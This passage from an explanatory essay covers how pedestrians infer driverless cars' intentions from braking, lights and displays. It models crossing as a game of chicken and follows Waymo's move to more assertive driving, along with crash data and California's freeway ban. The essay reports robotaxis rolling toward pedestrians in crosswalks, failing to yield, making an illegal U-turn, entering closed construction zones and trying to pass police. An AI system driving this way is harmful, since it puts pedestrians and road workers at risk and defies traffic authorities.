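The driver was cautious on the first day, but on the second he approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly moved forward again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided the front of the car by walking around it, both on the second day and after looking for a driver. Others slowed down or stopped. One person "waited for a while to see what it's going to do", started to cross, and had to stop again when the car moved.

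Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that most people will behave normally around driverless cars, and that designers may not need special lights or faces to replace a driver's gaze. However, they didn't film people meeting the same car with a visible driver, so "normal" is their own judgement from the videos. They also filmed on a university campus in Silicon Valley, where many people were excited to see the car and some took photos. One person who was annoyed by the car said they would have reacted much more negatively to a human driver.

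Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, report a field study of 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands, who changed their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver. Groups looked at this car for longer than lone pedestrians did, perhaps because an empty driver's seat gives a group something to talk about. When the car was an ordinary one, lone pedestrians looked for longer than groups.

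### Braking and lights

Inverse planning explains why a pedestrian can learn so much from a car's speed. A car that is going to stop for her loses nothing by slowing down, but a car that intends to go first wastes time, because it will have to speed up again. Suppose a car approaches at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and brakes and accelerates at 3 m/s². Cost is time in seconds, λ is 0.5, and the pedestrian initially thinks the car is equally likely to stop or go.

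| Car has slowed to | Time wasted if it isn't stopping | Probability that it is stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 0 s | 0.50 |
| 10 m/s | 0.11 s | 0.56 |
| 8 m/s | 0.44 s | 0.71 |
| 4 m/s | 1.78 s | 0.97 |

The time a car loses by slowing down grows with the square of the drop in speed, so a person watching learns little from gentle braking. That person can also be misled if the car slows for another reason, such as an object its software can't identify. Barry Brown, who studies how driverless cars interact with people in traffic, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that people show their intentions by driving slowly or quickly, and that computers have difficulty interpreting such interaction.

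A light on the car works differently, because a car that meant to go first could switch it on just as easily as one that meant to stop. An observer who assumes only that the car is efficient therefore learns nothing from the light. She has to know what it means and trust the manufacturer to use it honestly. If she does, she could learn from the light that the car is going to stop, even before it noticeably slows.

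Controlled studies support the idea that a car's motion influences pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews evidence that pedestrians are more likely to think a car is yielding, and to start crossing, when it stops farther from the crosswalk. This makes sense, since stopping so far back would serve no purpose if the car were going first. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a Chinese survey in which 589 people watched videos of approaching cars and were more inclined to wait when the car was faster or closer.

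*Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) uses data from a University of Leeds experiment in which people crossed between two approaching vehicles in an immersive laboratory. In some trials where the vehicle yielded, it showed a cyan light around its windscreen. People tended to cross either well before the vehicle slowed down or only once it was clearly safe. The researchers separated these groups at two-thirds of the vehicle's initial speed, which in the table above is 8 m/s.

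The early crossers therefore set off before they could tell much from the braking, and were probably relying on having enough time to get across. The late crossers waited until the vehicle's movement left little doubt. A light could change when people cross only by getting some of the late crossers to go early, and that would be an improvement only if the light were never wrong.

In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested displays on the road, using a car with a hidden driver. One display showed a human face, another a car symbol and a third an abstract design with only hints of human features. They also drove the car with no display. They collected 64 survey responses and over ten hours of video covering 520 pedestrians.

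Many people said they had still relied on the car's movement, although they wanted future driverless cars to communicate explicitly. They rated the face and the car symbol best for clarity, confidence and trust, and the abstract design worst. The face also attracted significantly more and longer glances, which could be a drawback because someone looking at a face on a car isn't watching the next lane. The ratings are good evidence that an unclear display is worse than a clear one, but they don't show that people cross sooner or more safely with a display than without one.

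Large and colleagues also discuss what a display should show people. Most researchers prefer a message about the car, such as that it has detected the pedestrian, to an instruction to cross. Britain's Highway Code likewise forbids drivers to wave pedestrians across at a zebra crossing. A car's signal can reliably indicate only what that car will do next, and the car behind it may not stop.

### A car that always gives way

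Pedestrians who understand perfectly how a driverless car behaves might use that knowledge to their advantage. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but would rather give way than collide. The losses in this table are illustrative and are measured in seconds of delay or an equivalent harm.

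| Pedestrian | Car | Cost to the pedestrian | Cost to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Goes | 5 | 0 |
| Steps out | Stops | 0 | 4 |
| Waits | Stops | 6 | 5 |
| Steps out | Goes | 1,000 | 300 |

The game has two equilibria. Either the pedestrian waits and the car goes, or she steps out and the car stops. Which one people settle on depends on how sure she is that the car will stop. If one human driver in 50 would fail to stop, stepping out has an average loss of 20, so she waits. If only one driverless car in 1,000 would fail to stop, the average loss is 1, so she steps out. At one in 200, waiting and stepping out are equally good for her.

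A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car commits first because she already knows how the car will respond, whereas in the merging example the car committed first. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, his model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity, which will slow driverless cars in urban traffic. He also thinks that this could help cities shift towards neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians.

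The argument depends on people being able to tell which cars are driverless. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball makes this point too, and expects uncertainty to keep people waiting while driverless and human-driven cars share the roads. In the example, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart should keep giving way until about 79% of cars are driverless. But today's robotaxis are often easy to recognise, so she could start taking advantage of them much sooner.

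The car also has to give way every time. One reason to expect this, according to Maclean's, is that manufacturers who accept liability for collisions will have to design cars that avoid any contact with pedestrians. But a car can avoid contact without always giving way, by moving off whenever a pedestrian hesitates and stopping if she steps out.

The values in the table are also guesses. Camara et al. (2021) show how to estimate the parameters of such a game from people's behaviour in virtual reality. Using those estimates would at least base the prediction on how people trade time against risk.

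### Robotaxis that stopped being polite

Cities with many robotaxis are the best place to look for the predicted behaviour. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in 15 American metropolitan areas. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley says that when one of Waymo's early cars reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, it would always let the other car go first. Millard-Ball's argument depends on drivers learning what to expect from driverless cars, and at least some evidently had.

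The evidence on pedestrians is less direct. *Wait or cross?* cites an Australian survey of 493 people, who reported a significantly higher intention to cross in front of driverless cars than human-driven ones in risky situations. Large and colleagues mention field studies in which people played with a seemingly driverless car to test its sensors, or were aggressive towards it. Other pedestrians felt less safe and crossed behind the car. None of this measures how often people step out in front of robotaxis on an ordinary day, or how much time the cars lose.

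Waymo then changed how its cars drive. In June 2025, SFist (2025) reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, noticed that they were generally driving more assertively and with more anticipation. A Waymo product director confirmed that engineers had been testing such behaviours.

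By December residents had noticed the change, and *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) collected their stories about it. One man said that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of it. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

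The cars' slowness fits Millard-Ball's claim that a car which always gives way will be slow, but they might have been slow even if nobody took advantage of them. Two of the delays had nothing to do with pedestrians playing chicken. In Ludwick's example, a car gets stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, though it now crosses the double yellow line to get past. One passenger had earlier spent several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

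Waymo says its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, and that those rules sometimes conflict. But residents described unsignalled lane changes and a rolling stop, and police in San Bruno saw one car make an illegal U-turn. These reports are anecdotes, and Waymo denies that its cars are designed to roll through stops.

Driverless cars probably don't always yield to pedestrians. *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes a Washington Post journalist, Fowler, who filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him in one week. He used a single crosswalk on a 35 mph road, where many human drivers didn't stop either. According to Slashdot, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, when deciding whether to stop. If so, a person who waits at the kerb may be giving the car evidence that she doesn't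 want to cross. She would have to step forward to show that she does, which a cautious person won't do in front of a car that might not stop.

### Crash records and regulators

A more assertive car might move traffic along but injure more people. GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025) summarises Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

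The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research organisation, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Its comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It finds 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

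The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in the same study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. Drivers behind the driverless cars seem to have coped fairly well with their braking, since we might expect more rear-end collisions if the cars were hard to predict.

But the study's data end in 2024, before the reports of assertive driving. For the later period, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put many more cars on the road. The falling rate is some evidence that assertiveness hasn't made the cars much more dangerous, although other software improvements could be hiding an effect.

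Crash and injury counts don't show how safe driverless cars are without mileage to compare them with. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of California's 572 driverless-car crashes by 19 November 2026, but that could simply reflect how many of the state's driverless cars are Waymo's. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 2,896 to 2,907. But in the places and years that IIHS studied, Waymo drove only about 0.02% as many miles as people did, far too few for its safety record to noticeably affect a city's totals.

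Crash statistics also leave out much of what a cautious person does before danger arises. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo estimates that a human driver would have braked later and hit the child at a higher speed. SlashGear's *'Horrifying Wake Up Call': CA Teamsters Demand Waymo's License Be Revoked* notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, which might have led a human driver to slow down beforehand. The federal road safety regulator is investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools.

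California has also tightened its rules. Police could previously ticket only human drivers, so the officers in San Bruno couldn't fine anyone for the U-turn. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

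On 11 November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones. Three had driven into a closed section of Route 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it.

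The DMV's complaint is about recognising construction zones and emergency vehicles, not about assertiveness. But in the second incident, the car failed to infer the police's goal. Most drivers who see patrol cars moving slowly across the lanes ahead will guess that the police want them to stay back, whereas a car that treats the patrol cars as slow traffic will try to pass them.

### Getting used to driverless cars

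Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* observes that on a busy street in Rome, residents cross calmly while tourists hesitate and then dash, because the residents know how the drivers behave. People could learn about driverless cars in the same way, but learning from their own experience would be slow. In the crossing game, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 200. A pedestrian would need about 600 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident of that, which would take about ten months at two encounters a day. Most people will probably rely on the cars' reputation instead.

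What people learn about driverless cars can also go out of date, because a company can change a whole fleet with a software update, while the drivers in a city don't all change their habits at once. The man who was in a crosswalk when a Waymo accelerated behind him told Bindley that it had caught him off guard, and that he then realised, correctly, that the company had made the cars more aggressive.

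An assertive car's influence might also fade. Suppose it edges forward to make pedestrians wait, but always stops if they step out anyway. At first people wait, because a human driver who edges forward often means to go. Once they learn that the car always stops, they can ignore the movement. They might even start to cross sooner when the car edges forward, if they take this as a sign that it has noticed them. The car could prevent this by sometimes not stopping, but that would be hard to defend at a crosswalk. It has a better option at a four-way stop, where it can go when its turn comes and other drivers have little reason to test it. According to Bindley, a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to go first.

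The experiments described so far can't show which of these changes will happen. Dragan's study of people standing near HERB suggests that familiarity can make them overconfident, but it covered only a single training session with a robot arm. Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed brief encounters with a car that was still a novelty, which they acknowledge may have affected how people behaved. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to follow the same pedestrians for months while the cars' software stayed the same. If the software changed, they couldn't tell whether people were behaving differently because they had grown used to the cars or because the cars drove differently.
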